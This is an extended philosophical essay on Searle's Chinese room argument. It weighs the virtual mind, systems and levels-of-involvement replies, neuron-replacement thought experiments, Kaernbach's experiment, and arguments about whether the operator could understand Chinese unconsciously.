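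Another of Cole's arguments separates the virtual mind reply from the systems reply. Cole imagines a program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language describe a different life and deny any knowledge of the other language. If the answers express two minds, only one of them knows Korean, so the minds can't be identical to each other, and they can't both be identical to the one system that produces the answers. Cole infers that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them, much as two characters in a video game are distinct from the console.

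A supporter of the systems reply could dispute the last step. If one department of a company reads Korean and another doesn't, it would still be natural to say that the company can read Korean. But this fits badly with the idea of a single system with a single set of beliefs, a problem the virtual mind reply avoids.

The video game also shows the weak point in Cole's reasoning. A game character can have a name, a past and a bad temper that the console doesn't share, yet hardly anyone thinks the character understands anything. Similarly, a novelist can write a character's letters, expressing memories and opinions quite unlike the novelist's own. So we can't conclude that the Chinese answers express another mind just because they don't express the operator's. Cole's argument shows only whose understanding it would be if there were any.

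### A conscious operator inside a brain

In his 1980 commentary on Searle, Haugeland avoided this gap by starting with someone who certainly does understand and putting the operator to work inside her brain. He imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer stimulate one another. Whenever one neuron would have stimulated the next, a tiny, extremely fast demon does so instead, and the second neuron responds as it normally would. The woman talks and behaves as before.

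The demon is a conscious agent who intervenes at every step, and he needn't understand a word the woman says. If an implementer's conscious involvement were enough to prevent understanding, the woman would have lost her understanding. Searle didn't draw that conclusion, but replied that her neurons still have the right causal powers and just need some help from the demon.

Hofstadter and Dennett accuse Searle of adopting the systems reply at this point. He focuses on the woman and ignores the demon, although he had insisted on focusing on the operator in the Chinese room. Searle can consistently answer that the woman still has a living brain, while the room contains no brain except the operator's. But this answer depends on what the system is made of. In giving it, Searle concedes that an operator inside a person who understands can carry out steps deliberately without understanding the result.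 The answer also counts against Fodor's claim that an intervening man stops the program from running, at least if the woman's understanding depends on a program.

The demon has to respond to what the neurons do. Suppose he instead followed a timetable, stimulating each neuron at a fixed moment without checking the others. With luck, the woman's brain might go through the same states. But if a friend had asked her a different question, the demon would still have stimulated the neurons at the same moments. The neurons would fail the mapping condition for the same reason as the clockwork toy that happened to make the right moves for A B A A. A supporter of strong AI can therefore count the helpful demon as part of an implementation and exclude the one with the timetable, without asking how aware either demon is.

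In Haugeland's example all the neurons are still there. In the case of Otto, surgeons replace damaged neurons one at a time with artificial ones that Searle controls from the Chinese room. After a single replacement, nobody would say that Otto has stopped understanding English. Nor would anyone take Searle's ignorance as evidence about Otto, since Searle sees only a light and some switches and doesn't know that Otto exists. As the disease progresses, Searle has more lights to watch but learns nothing more about Otto. His ignorance is no better evidence when he controls a billion neurons than when he controlled one.

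The operator would need superhuman speed. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If each sent only one signal a second, and the operator took one second to handle each signal, one second of Otto's life would take about 2,700 years. Early in the process, such delays would ruin the experiment, because one late signal would disturb the healthy neurons around it. Once every neuron was artificial, they could all slow down together if the world around Otto slowed down too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. Someone who disagrees with him has an objection that applies to any slow operator, conscious or not.

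In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers turns a Chinese speaker's brain into the Chinese room step by step. He first replaces each of her neurons with a small demon that receives and sends the same signals. One demon then also takes over its neighbour's work, keeping track of the neighbour's state on a slip of paper. This continues until a single demon runs the whole brain from an enormous collection of slips. The inside of the skull now differs in no important way from the Chinese room, since each contains one operator, one set of rules and a great deal of paper.

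Chalmers regards the demon as a causal facilitator whose conscious states have no bearing on the properties of the system. He says there would be "two mental systems realized within the same physical space", and the organisation that gives rise to the Chinese speaker's experiences would be quite different from the one that gives rise to the demon's. The slips of paper matter to this claim because they change one another's contents, through the demon, in the same pattern in which the neurons used to affect one another, so they aren't just an inert record of what the brain once did.

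### When the brain's owner would stop understanding

Searle thinks Otto understands English at the start. If he also thinks that a system run by an operator with a program understands nothing, Otto must lose his understanding at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks when and why this would happen.

One possibility is that Otto loses his understanding of English all at once. He would understand it with, say, forty billion artificial neurons and not at all with one more. It is very hard to believe that a single cell could matter so much when its replacement affects its neighbours in exactly the same way.

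It is easier to believe that his understanding would fade. But Otto's behaviour wouldn't change, because by hypothesis the artificial neurons send the same signals as the old ones, so his muscles receive the same commands. Halfway through, he would still discuss novels, make puns and insist that he understood every word. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn described this result in 1980 to parody Searle's position. If chips replaced more and more of your brain cells, he wrote, you would keep on speaking exactly as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it".

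Searle didn't regard this as absurd. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* he imagined a patient whose doctors gradually replace his brain with silicon chips, and described three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. It might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same, so that as he went blind he heard his own voice, outside his control, telling the doctors he could see perfectly well. Or he might keep his mental life but become paralysed. Searle thought only experience could show which would happen.

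The second outcome is hard to reconcile with the conditions of Otto's case. If Otto were horrified to hear himself speak, his horror would presumably make some neuron fire that wouldn't have fired otherwise. But the artificial neurons fire exactly as the originals would have. So either his horror has no physical effect or he doesn't notice that anything is wrong. Chalmers argues on similar grounds that the experiences of someone in Otto's position would most likely not fade at all.

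The argument from gradual change isn't a proof, because understanding might be vague in the way that a heap is. If a man removes a heap of sand grain by grain, there is no grain whose removal ends the heap, but eventually the heap is gone. But anyone can watch a heap shrink, whereas nobody, including Otto, could detect that his understanding was going. Searle can hold that it goes anyway only because he believes that understanding depends on some power of neurons beyond their effects on one another. He says it is an empirical question which other materials might have such powers. Someone who doesn't believe that understanding depends on such a power has little reason to think that Otto would ever stop understanding.

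The operator's awareness seems to make no difference to what happens to Otto. If an electronic controller took over halfway through and set the same valves at the same times, someone who thought Otto still understood English would hardly change her mind, and neither would someone who thought he had already stopped. This is the best support for the view that the operator's level of involvement is irrelevant, because it doesn't require agreement on whether programs can produce understanding.

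### The water pipes

Searle imagines a man who turns valves on water pipes to copy the activity of a Chinese speaker's brain, a system that closely resembles Otto's artificial neurons. Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He thinks the pipes copy the formal structure of the neurons' activity but leave out what matters, the brain's power to produce mental states.

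The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the water-pipe version relies on different evidence from the original room. In the original, Searle could appeal to the fact that he himself wouldn't understand. With the pipes, he is only helping a physical process along, and the verdict depends on the intuition that waterworks aren't the sort of thing that understands, which is Leibniz's intuition about the mill. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil turned this intuition against Searle by observing that the brain works by changing neurotransmitter concentrations, which are just as meaningless in themselves as water in a pipe.

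Most people will probably feel that Otto understands English and that the pipes don't understand Chinese. Yet the operator might do almost the same work in both cases, using the same rules and valves and understanding just as little. Otto has a face and a past, and he answers when someone speaks to him. Searle anticipated this reaction when he discussed a robot with a simulated brain. He agreed that people would find it irresistible to attribute a mind to such a robot until they learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols he didn't understand. Then, he thought, they would regard it as an ingenious mechanical dummy.

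Otto's case makes it harder to be sure. His wife might still be unable to think of her husband as a dummy after learning about the operator and the valves, particularly if he had been talking to her throughout the operation. Neither her reaction nor Searle's confidence about the pipes proves whether there is understanding, and the two reactions can't both be right if only the program matters. Anyone who accepts both must explain what living tissue, or a human history, adds to the program.

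### Doubts about a second mind

Many people who accept that the operator's ignorance proves little about the whole system still find it hard to believe in an extra mind. In 2002 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose expressed this doubt by imagining Searle's gymnasium expanded to the size of India, with the whole population doing the processing. He found it very implausible that a "disembodied 'understanding'" could arise from people carrying out an algorithm if doing so did not affect their own consciousness in any way.

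The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had imagined something similar in "The Game", a story he published in 1961 under the name A. Dneprov. In a stadium, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours receiving binary numbers from students nearby, doing a small calculation and passing on the result. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

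Cole had tried to reverse this intuition in 1984. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of its work, such as receiving a dose of neurotransmitter and squirting some at its neighbours. If someone told these neurons that their activity produced a person who understood English, they would find it wildly implausible, and they would be wrong. The example shows that those who carry out a process may find it incredible that the process amounts to a mind even when it does. Their incredulity is therefore weak evidence, although the example doesn't show that Penrose is mistaken about India.

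Penrose's resistance also comes from his wider view that no computation can account for consciousness, which he defends with separate arguments based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He doesn't need the example of India if those arguments succeed, and if they fail, the example is mostly a report of what he finds credible.

Harnad, who defended Searle's argument against the systems reply in 1989, objects to the virtual mind partly on grounds of method. Perlis had defended the idea with an argument that he traced to Maudlin, and in their symposium with Hayes, Harnad dismissed it as a desperate piece of metaphysics. Everyone agreed that the operator's head contained one mind before he started memorising, he argued, and to say that it now contains two because he has learned some rules for arranging shapes is to posit a second mind to save a theory. Harnad also connects understanding with feeling,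 so the second mind would have to be a conscious subject with its own experiences, and memorising a book seems unlikely to produce one.

This is a fair demand for evidence, and the defender has little to offer apart from the Chinese answers and the analogy with brains. But Searle also needs evidence if he says that there is definitely no second mind. Maudlin wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", and he is right that the operator's own report does not rule them out. Shaffer takes a middle position in a 2009 paper on the logic of the argument. He thinks that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but that a version about mere possibility succeeds, because in some possible worlds understanding emerges from sufficiently complex symbol manipulation.

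### Kaernbach's experiment

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach looked for the second mind in a laboratory experiment. He gave people a task based on a finite algebraic field, a small set of numbers that can be added and multiplied according to the usual laws of arithmetic. In the field with three numbers, for example, 2 + 2 = 1, because the count returns to 0 after 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters in the questions, the rules and the answers. If K, P and T stood for 0, 1 and 2, the rule for that sum would be to respond to T and T with P.

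Participants looked up the rules in a table and eventually learned them by heart, as Searle's operator does. They mastered the task, but those whom Kaernbach hadn't told about the arithmetic didn't report knowing what the letters meant. So far this agrees with Searle.

Kaernbach then looked for signs of understanding that the participants couldn't report. He compared their reaction times on different questions with those of a control group who knew what the task was about. If something in the uninformed participants was treating the letters as numbers, they might be quick and slow on the same questions as the informed group. The two groups' reaction times correlated quite highly, but Kaernbach could explain this by memory load and response priming, in which earlier events make a particular response easier to give. These would affect both groups whether or not the letters meant anything to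 them. He found no trace of tacit knowledge of the meaning.

The result counts against the simple idea that people who internalise rules thereby acquire a hidden understanding of what the symbols stand for. It bears much less on the virtual mind reply. Cole's second mind has its own memories and beliefs, and defenders of strong AI need not expect a table of sums to produce such a mind. It is also unclear whether a second mind would affect the participant's reaction times. If that mind consisted in the steps he was carrying out, it would be as fast as he was, and its understanding wouldn't make him quicker.

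Kaernbach's uninformed participants knew how every letter combined with every other, which is all that the rules of a finite field determine. The informed group also knew that the letters stood for numbers, and could connect them with everything else they knew about arithmetic. The uninformed participants moved from the Reading level of involvement to Recall, and perhaps towards the Practised level, but the letters remained unconnected with their knowledge of numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about practice without integration, where it found no understanding, than about minds other than the participant's.

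### Combining the two replies

The levels-of-involvement reply is about what strong AI predicts for the operator, while the virtual mind reply is about whether strong AI predicts a mind at all. The two replies can still agree about most cases if the first is corrected so that the operator's understanding depends on integration. The table assumes that each system runs a program that is sufficient according to strong AI.

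| Case | Prediction about the operator | Prediction about another mind |
|---|---|---|
| He reads the rules from a book | He doesn't understand Chinese | A distinct mind understands it |
| He has memorised the rules and applies them deliberately | He doesn't understand Chinese | A distinct mind understands it |
| The rules run unnoticed but isolated in his brain | He doesn't understand Chinese | A distinct mind understands it |
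| The rules run unnoticed and draw on his own memories and beliefs | He understands Chinese | None needed |

The middle column comes from the levels-of-involvement reply and the last from the virtual mind reply. The two replies are compatible because integration and Cole's test identify the same person. If the Chinese answers give the operator's height, breakfast and opinions, and he can act on the questions, then the mind they express is his. If they give somebody else's, any understanding belongs to that other person. A defender can therefore say that the program determines whether there is understanding, and that its connections with a person's memories and actions determine whether the understanding is his.

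This combination also gives a better answer to the dilemma about running the same program. The operator who runs the native speaker's program doesn't have to be an exception to strong AI, because the program produces understanding, but not in him. The defender must then accept a second mind in the room and another in the head of anyone who memorises the rules, which Penrose and Harnad refuse to do.

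Some versions of the two replies can't be combined. Fodor and Hayes deny that the conscious operator runs the program at all, and if they are right, nothing in the room could create a virtual mind. Hayes expects a second mind to appear only once the rules are compiled into the operator's brain. He therefore thinks the operator's level of involvement determines whether a second mind exists, while Cole and Chalmers think it makes no difference. The same disagreement would arise over Otto. If a conscious operator can't run a program, Otto should lose any understanding that depends on the program when Searle takes over the controls, and regain it when an electronic controller replaces him.

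A defender who accepts the virtual mind reply also has less need of the levels-of-involvement reply against Searle. If the operator only implements the program, his failure to understand Chinese doesn't count against strong AI, even if strong AI makes the same prediction about him at every level of involvement. The levels then matter for a narrower question, which is what would have to change in the operator for him to understand Chinese himself. Someone who can't believe in the second mind has to rely more on the levels, because without a second mind, strong AI can withstand Searle's argument only if the operator isn't running the right program.

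## Whether the operator could understand Chinese without knowing it

Defenders of the systems reply and the virtual mind reply accept the operator's word that he understands no Chinese, but a few critics think he might understand Chinese without knowing it.

Their objection concerns whether the operator is aware of *understanding* the symbols, whereas the levels of involvement differ in whether he is aware of the *rules*. A person can have one kind of awareness without the other. A native speaker of English knows that she understands an English sentence but doesn't know what rules her brain applies to it. The woman who works out the German case endings as she orders dinner is aware of both the rules and her understanding. The operator is aware of the rules but not of any understanding, and Searle concludes from this that he has none.

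In his 1980 article, Searle says it seems to him "quite obvious" that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese stories.

1. If the operator understood Chinese, it would seem to him that he did.
2. It seems to him that he doesn't.
3. Therefore he doesn't understand Chinese.

The first step is true of almost everyone. A person can tell whether she knows Finnish without taking a test. But the operator's situation is so unusual that the step needs a defence in his case.

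### Hauser's objection

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, suggests that the operator may understand Chinese unconsciously. In a 2002 chapter summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accuses Searle of a Cartesian bias. Descartes found that he could clearly imagine existing without his body and inferred that he could exist without it. Hauser thinks that Searle, like Descartes, moves too quickly from how things seem to him to how they are. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but nothing guarantees it. An operator who understood Chinese without the usual awareness would be abnormal, but he would still understand it. González (2012), in *La Pieza China*, also asks whether the thought experiment has a Cartesian bias.

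But Searle's inference is better than Descartes's. Imagining something clearly is poor evidence that it is possible. Someone can clearly imagine that 91 is prime, which is impossible because 91 is 7 times 13. By contrast, if it seems to a person that she knows no Finnish, she almost certainly knows none. Hauser therefore needs a reason to distrust this kind of evidence in the operator's case.

His reason is that the case is abnormal by design. Someone who knows no Chinese can usually tell that she doesn't, and so can anyone who questions her in Chinese. Searle arranges the room so that these two kinds of evidence conflict. The people outside have every reason to think they are dealing with someone who understands Chinese, but the operator is sure that he doesn't, and Searle sides with the operator.

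Hauser objects that the operator's own impression doesn't have this authority under the theories Searle is attacking. Behaviourism requires only intelligent behaviour for thought, and functionalism also requires that the right procedures produce that behaviour. Neither requires the operator to be aware of understanding. His lack of the right conscious experiences would be decisive only under a theory that requires them for thought, and an experiment meant to choose between these theories shouldn't assume that one of them is true.

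Hauser makes a similar point about pocket calculators, which he believes really do calculate. Even if everyone agrees that a calculator has no awareness, that doesn't settle whether it calculates. They could conclude that it doesn't, or that calculating doesn't require awareness. In the same way, the operator's lack of any feeling of understanding is consistent with both the view that he doesn't understand Chinese and the view that understanding doesn't require the feeling.

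Hauser also doubts the second step. Nobody has run such a program by hand, so Searle can report only how he imagines it would seem. Hauser thinks a person working on paper would be too slow to hold a conversation, and a person working in his head would make so many mistakes that the program would crash or produce nonsense. If someone did manage it, Hauser suspects he would become aware of what the symbols meant. Zinbiel, who dislikes Searle's argument as much as Hauser does, finds this deeply implausible. Even if Hauser is right, such an operator would know that he understood Chinese, so he wouldn't be an example of unconscious understanding.

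The objection shows that the first step isn't a truth of logic. But the only reason it gives to think that the operator understands Chinese is the answers he passes out of the room.

### Gozzano's two notions of understanding

Gozzano reaches a similar doubt by considering the native speaker outside the room who judges the answers. The judge has to check that the answers are grammatical and that they make sense as replies to the questions. The operator passes both checks by manipulating shapes. Gozzano argues that Searle has had to suppose that syntax is enough to pass a semantic test in order to show that it isn't enough for semantics.

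Gozzano explains this odd result by distinguishing two notions of semantics. From the judge's point of view, semantics means picking out the right things and saying what is true, which the judge could test by asking the operator to point out a red jacket. From the operator's point of view, it means being able to inspect what his words mean. Gozzano thinks the operator can succeed in the first way while failing in the second. He then applies the same distinction to understanding. The judge looks for understanding, and the operator lacks the *consciousness* of understanding. Searle would have to show that nobody can understand without being conscious of understanding.

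Gozzano next distinguishes being conscious *of* a symbol from being conscious *that* it means something. He illustrates the first with SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd described in 1972. It controls a simulated robot arm that moves blocks, pyramids and spheres. If someone tells it to put a pyramid on a big blue block, it can report what it is doing and why. Gozzano regards it as conscious of its actions in the very simple sense that it keeps a record of its steps. He adds that this isn't trivial, since people often can't describe how they do things they are good at.

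The operator can also report which symbols he has handled. This requires talking about the symbols, which Gozzano compares to using a metalanguage, a language for describing another language. But the operator can't report what the symbols mean. When he reads English, he is conscious that a sentence has a certain content, and Gozzano thinks Searle recognises only this kind of consciousness as understanding.

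Gozzano's main example is a first French lesson. The teacher tells a beginner that "voiture" means the same as "car". Five minutes earlier, the word was as meaningless to her as a Chinese character is to the operator. Now she can point to a car, say "voiture" and see how the teacher reacts. According to Gozzano, until the teacher confirms that she is right, or she has some other reliable basis for using the word, she is conscious *of* making the sound but not yet conscious *that* she is saying "voiture".

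Someone learning a language then passes from the first kind of consciousness to the second. Children learn their first language this way, by connecting sounds that are at first meaningless to them with how people behave. If learners had to be conscious of meanings from the beginning, nobody could start. And if small children, and perhaps animals, have simple thoughts about things, those thoughts can't require consciousness of meanings either.

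Gozzano draws a weak and a strong conclusion. The weak one is that Searle ignores the early stage of learning and so leaves unclear how people come to understand their first language. The strong one is that Searle's argument undermines itself. Searle relies on consciousness *that*, which requires consciousness *of*, and strong AI can explain consciousness *of*. Gozzano argues that because Searle doesn't recognise this more basic kind, he can't rely on consciousness *that* either, and his argument is no longer compelling.

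The strong conclusion doesn't follow. Searle may not draw the distinction, but he never denies that the operator is conscious of the symbols, and he describes a man who recognises them by their shapes. If this kind of consciousness is only a precondition for the other, the operator can have it and still not know what anything means, as Searle says. The weak conclusion is fairer, but showing that a man doesn't understand Chinese doesn't require explaining how anybody learns it.

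The French lesson is also poor evidence for unconscious understanding. The teacher has already told the beginner what "voiture" means, so she is only checking a belief she has. The comparison would be closer if the teacher had said the word without explaining it. Even then, as Gozzano points out, the beginner could compare the word with the things that make its use correct, because she can see cars. The operator can't do this. In terms of the levels of involvement, her French is becoming integrated with her perception and action in a way that his Chinese isn't, which helps to explain why he doesn't understand it.

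The judge's approval is also weak evidence that the operator understands Chinese. A tourist who reads a sentence aloud from a phrase book may make sense to a waiter without understanding it, because somebody else chose the words. Pointing to a red jacket would be better evidence, but the operator in Searle's room can't do that because the rule book only tells him which characters to return in response to others. So he lacks part of what Gozzano counts as understanding from the judge's point of view, and he also lacks the consciousness of understanding.

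Gozzano shows that Searle needs to defend the premise that understanding requires being conscious of what one's words mean. Hauser questions the same premise, and Searle had several replies.

### Searle's first-person point of view

In his 1980 reply to his critics, Searle gave the maxim "always insist on the first-person point of view" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He thinks mental states have a "first-person ontology", meaning that they exist only as somebody's experience. In 1992 he wrote that the mind consists of *qualia*, or subjective experiences, "right down to the ground". Dennett and other critics saw signs of dualism in the maxim. Searle denies that he is a dualist, because he also holds that the brain causes these experiences and that they occur in it.

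If Searle is right, the operator's lack of any experience of understanding Chinese is enough to establish that the operator doesn't understand it. Understanding might be like pain in this respect. Someone who feels no pain isn't in pain, and there is no further fact about it for her to be wrong about.

Searle could therefore reject Hauser's claim that he trusts first-person reports too much. When critics asked how he knew that other people understood anything, he replied that his argument was about what he attributes to them, not how he knows it. In his reply to the 1990 commentaries, he wrote that he gives no special authority to people's knowledge of their own conscious states.

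Understanding, unlike pain, doesn't have to be felt. A proofreader may understand every sentence on a page while thinking only about the commas, and someone fast asleep still understands English. Searle said in 1982 that understanding isn't the name of a feeling or experience. His connection principle also allows unconscious mental states if they could in principle become conscious, so even on his view the operator might have some understanding that he hasn't noticed.

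The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that makes it harder to define understanding by experience. Someone asks a man for the sum of 5 and 7, and he correctly answers 12, but while listening he had the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If his experience determines what he understood, he understood a question nobody had asked. Yet he might then count out twelve coins and explain that he had added five and seven, so that nobody could discover the mistake. It seems more natural to say that he understood the actual question and had a peculiar experience at the same time. This example doesn't show that the operator understands Chinese, though, because he can't do anything comparable with the Chinese questions.

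Searle has another reply that doesn't depend on anybody's testimony. In a 1988 passage that Hauser quotes, Searle says he uses the story to remind readers of a conceptual truth, that manipulating the symbols of a language is different from understanding what they mean. He says his point isn't that he feels inclined to deny understanding Chinese, when perhaps he does understand it.

Hauser answers that running a program is a physical process that takes place in time, not purely the manipulation of symbols according to their form. He adds that in practice nobody doubts that the "cherry" entries in a cherry farmer's spreadsheet refer to cherries, any more than they doubt what the farmer means by the word. He also accuses Searle of arguing in a circle, because Searle usually uses the room to support the claim that syntax isn't enough for semantics, but uses the same claim to defend the result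 in the room when someone questions it.

Searle can avoid the circularity by relying on the conceptual truth alone. The operator would then be only an illustration, and it wouldn't matter whether he was right about himself or how consciously he followed the rules. But the room would no longer be a test of what strong AI predicts, which is how Searle introduced it.

### The word for hamburger

Searle's best evidence that the operator doesn't understand Chinese is that, even after memorising the whole program, he can't say what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. He knows what the English word means, and he can use it to order a hamburger or complain that one is burned. This evidence doesn't depend on how anything feels to him.

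Anyone can check this by asking him in English. Hauser's division of the evidence into the operator's feelings and his behaviour therefore leaves something out. People who see only the slips of paper have evidence that someone in the room understands Chinese, but a person who could also watch and question the operator would have evidence that *he* doesn't. Searle could replace the first step of his inference with a claim that even a behaviourist could accept: if the operator understood Chinese, he could use some of the information in the messages.

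A critic might answer that understanding a word doesn't require being able to translate or explain it. A small child may understand "hamburger" without being able to say what it means. But the child can show that she understands by reaching for the hamburger and leaving the salad.

Gozzano's red jacket example tests whether the operator understands Chinese without requiring him to explain anything in words. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese to point to the jacket. If he consciously follows the rule book, he passes out some characters, perhaps promising to help, and doesn't point. The rules fully explain his response, so there is no reason to think he also understood the request. If his arm pointed without his knowing why, like the hand that moved to the pocket in Hayes's example, any understanding might belong to a second mind in the same head. If he pointed and could also say what he had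 been asked to do, he would understand Chinese and know that he did.

We could show that the *operator* understood Chinese without knowing it only if the messages influenced his own thoughts and plans. Suppose that whenever a note says the building is on fire, he feels uneasy and decides to go out, telling himself that he needs some air. He would resemble Searle's hypnotised man, who obeys an order without knowing it. If many different notes affected him in suitable ways, we could reasonably say that he understood Chinese unconsciously. Hauser is therefore right that this is possible, but the operator with the rule book lacks the integration it would require.

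Whether the operator understands Chinese also depends partly on how one defines understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that nobody can settle whether a computer understands without a definition that provides a test. Schank had offered one in 1978, when he said that his program understood a story if it could create a linked causal chain of concepts representing what had happened. An operator who worked through the program could write out this chain on scratch paper. By Schank's standard, a story could be understood without anyone being aware of its meaning.

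Simon and Eisenstadt set a higher standard. They held that a system learns what words mean by associating them with the things they stand for, which it detects through its senses. They thought some existing programs met this standard but the operator didn't. Their definition doesn't mention consciousness, so a person can agree with Searle that the operator understands no Chinese without accepting his view that the mind is essentially conscious.

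The psychologist Steven Pinker suspected the whole dispute was about the English word "understand", which people hesitate to use outside stereotypical conditions. He may be right about some abnormal cases. If the operator kept feeling uneasy at notes about fires without knowing why, two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to say he understood the notes. But Searle's operator isn't a borderline case, because the notes don't affect him that way.

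### The operator as a witness

The operator can usually tell what he understands. Searle also treats the operator's lack of understanding as evidence that running the program doesn't produce understanding, since he argues that no computer has anything the man doesn't have. This is appealing partly because the operator is inside the room and carries out every step, so it seems that nothing could escape his notice.

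In the blog essay "Searle's Inside Man", Zinbiel argues that this closeness is misleading. The essay distinguishes four ways a person judging a program might be involved with it.

1. He looks at parts of it, like the visitor to Leibniz's mill.
2. He watches every line go past as the program runs.
3. He presses a button to run each line, as a programmer does when looking for a mistake.
4. He carries out each line himself, like Searle's operator.

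Zinbiel's four cases form a different scale from the one that runs from reading the rules to having them run unnoticed. The judge is conscious of what he is looking at in all four, and the last case is the man who reads and obeys the rule book, which is the first case on the other scale.

A judge who moves up Zinbiel's scale attends more closely to the individual steps and how they are connected. But he also works more slowly, which can make larger patterns harder to see, and he has less attention left for thinking about them. Zinbiel compares him to someone who reads a novel by writing out the grammatical parts of every sentence, and who would probably learn less about the plot than someone reading at normal speed. The operator would also have forgotten almost every earlier step by the time he finished an answer. Speeding everything up wouldn't help, because he would forget faster too.

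Working through a program can still reveal something about it. Zinbiel imagines a crude program that treats "The cat sat on the mat" the same as "The bork sat on the zork". Someone carrying out its steps might notice this, which would be good evidence that the program had no grasp of cats. But Searle's operator reports only that he can't make sense of the symbols, not that he has found such a flaw. Zinbiel points out that more sophisticated programs would be harder to make sense of, so the operator's confusion might increase as the program improved.

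The operator's opinion has little to do with whether the program understands Chinese, as changing the operator shows. Zinbiel imagines a brain-damaged operator who remembers only the last rule he followed. The room's answers would be as good as before, but nobody would ask this man whether the program understood Chinese. Zinbiel thinks an ordinary operator has the same limitation to a lesser degree, since he couldn't keep billions of numbers and their relations in mind. A reader's comment under the essay suggests an operator who speaks Chinese. If he followed the rule book, the room's answers would again be the same. He would say he understood every word, but that wouldn't show that the program understood anything.

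The operator's report also stays the same when the program changes. An operator who knew no Chinese would say that he understood nothing, whether he was running Schank's restaurant program, a paper version of a modern language model (Zinbiel's example), or instructions to return characters at random. His report is therefore useless for finding out whether a program understands.

Asking the room doesn't solve the problem, because a programmer could write the answer into the rule book whether or not anything in the room understood the question. Zinbiel, for example, expects the room to answer "Of course I know" if someone asks in Chinese whether it knows what the conversation has been about, and the rule book could include that answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of how unreliable such statements can be. When asked in 2024, ChatGPT said that it understood English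 words. Minutes later, when asked about Searle's argument, it said that it didn't truly understand meaning in the human sense.

Zinbiel's argument doesn't show that the operator is wrong about himself. When the operator considers whether he understands Chinese, he uses his own brain and doesn't consult the rule book, which makes him a poor judge of the program but a reasonable judge of what he knows. A native speaker of Chinese observes none of the steps by which her brain processes a sentence, so she wouldn't reach the first place on Zinbiel's scale. She can still say what the sentence means because the results of those steps inform her beliefs. The operator carries out every step, but the results leave the room on a slip of paper without informing his beliefs in this way.

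## What it means for the predictions to be unrefuted

The levels-of-involvement reply ends with the claim that the Chinese room leaves strong AI's prediction unrefuted. Searle disagreed, calling strong AI "rather easy to refute" in a 1990 article quoted in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium*. But even if the prediction is unrefuted, that gives it little support, because the same is true of both well-confirmed theories and claims that nobody has ever checked.

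Suppose an engineer predicts that a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry. If the bridge collapses under such a lorry, the prediction is *refuted*. If the lorry crosses safely, the prediction has been *tested and has survived*. If only cyclists have used the bridge, the prediction is *untested*, even if a lorry has brought down a different bridge nearby. If the engineer instead predicts that the bridge will carry any suitable load, but calls a load suitable only if the bridge carries it, the prediction is *untestable*, because no load could prove her wrong.

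On the narrower version of strong AI, a program gives a person an understanding of Chinese only if it is integrated with the rest of his mind. This version implies that the operator with the rule book won't understand Chinese, and he reports that he doesn't. It might seem to have survived a test. But Searle's theory leads to the same report, and evidence favours one theory over another only if one of them makes it more probable. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

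odds after the report = odds before × P(report | narrower theory) / P(report | Searle's theory).

Both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too. A reader who thought the odds were four to one against the narrower theory should think the same after hearing about the room. The narrower theory is untested because the prediction that matters concerns an operator whose Chinese is integrated, and the room contains no such operator.

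Other versions of strong AI earn other verdicts.

| Version of strong AI | What it implies about the operator with the rule book | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever runs the right program understands Chinese | He understands Chinese | Refuted, if he runs the right program and is right about himself |
| Running the right program produces understanding in someone or something | Nothing definite | Untested |
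| Running the right program gives a person understanding if, and only if, it is integrated with his own mind | He doesn't understand Chinese | Untested |
| The right program is whichever one turns out to produce understanding | Nothing | Untestable |

### The luminous room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle in *Scientific American* in 1990 with an example of a test that goes wrong. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the example, someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell's theory is false.

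The man is right that the room is dark, but he is wrong about what the theory predicts. The length of an electromagnetic wave is the speed of light divided by its frequency, so waving the magnet three times a second produces waves 100,000 kilometres long. To produce visible light, he would have to wave it more than 400 trillion times a second. According to the levels-of-involvement reply, Searle makes a similar mistake. The operator's report is true, but he gives it under conditions in which the theory doesn't predict understanding.

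The comparison fits other replies to Searle better, though. The magnet in the dark room does produce waves, but they are too slow for anyone to see. Steven Pinker, who endorsed the comparison, argued that Searle had likewise slowed down the mental computations until people no longer thought of them as understanding. On this view, there could be understanding in the room that nobody recognises. A supporter of the systems reply can say that, and so can Hauser, who thinks the operator may understand Chinese without knowing it. But according to the levels-of-involvement reply, the operator has no understanding of Chinese to overlook.

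The same magnet would give off light if someone could wave it fast enough, but Searle's operator won't know the Chinese word for "hamburger" however fast he works. For him to understand the word, the program would have to connect with his own beliefs and memories, which would make it a different program. His failure to understand therefore doesn't refute the theory Searle is attacking, just as waving a wooden spoon without producing light wouldn't refute Maxwell's.

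A more serious difference is that Maxwell's equations give the wavelength for any rate of oscillation, so a physicist can work out in advance that the room will stay dark. Strong AI has no equation for how much integration a person needs, and its defenders spelled out the requirement only after Searle had published his argument. Physicists were also able to test Maxwell's theory properly when Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s, whereas nobody has produced an operator with integrated rules for Chinese.

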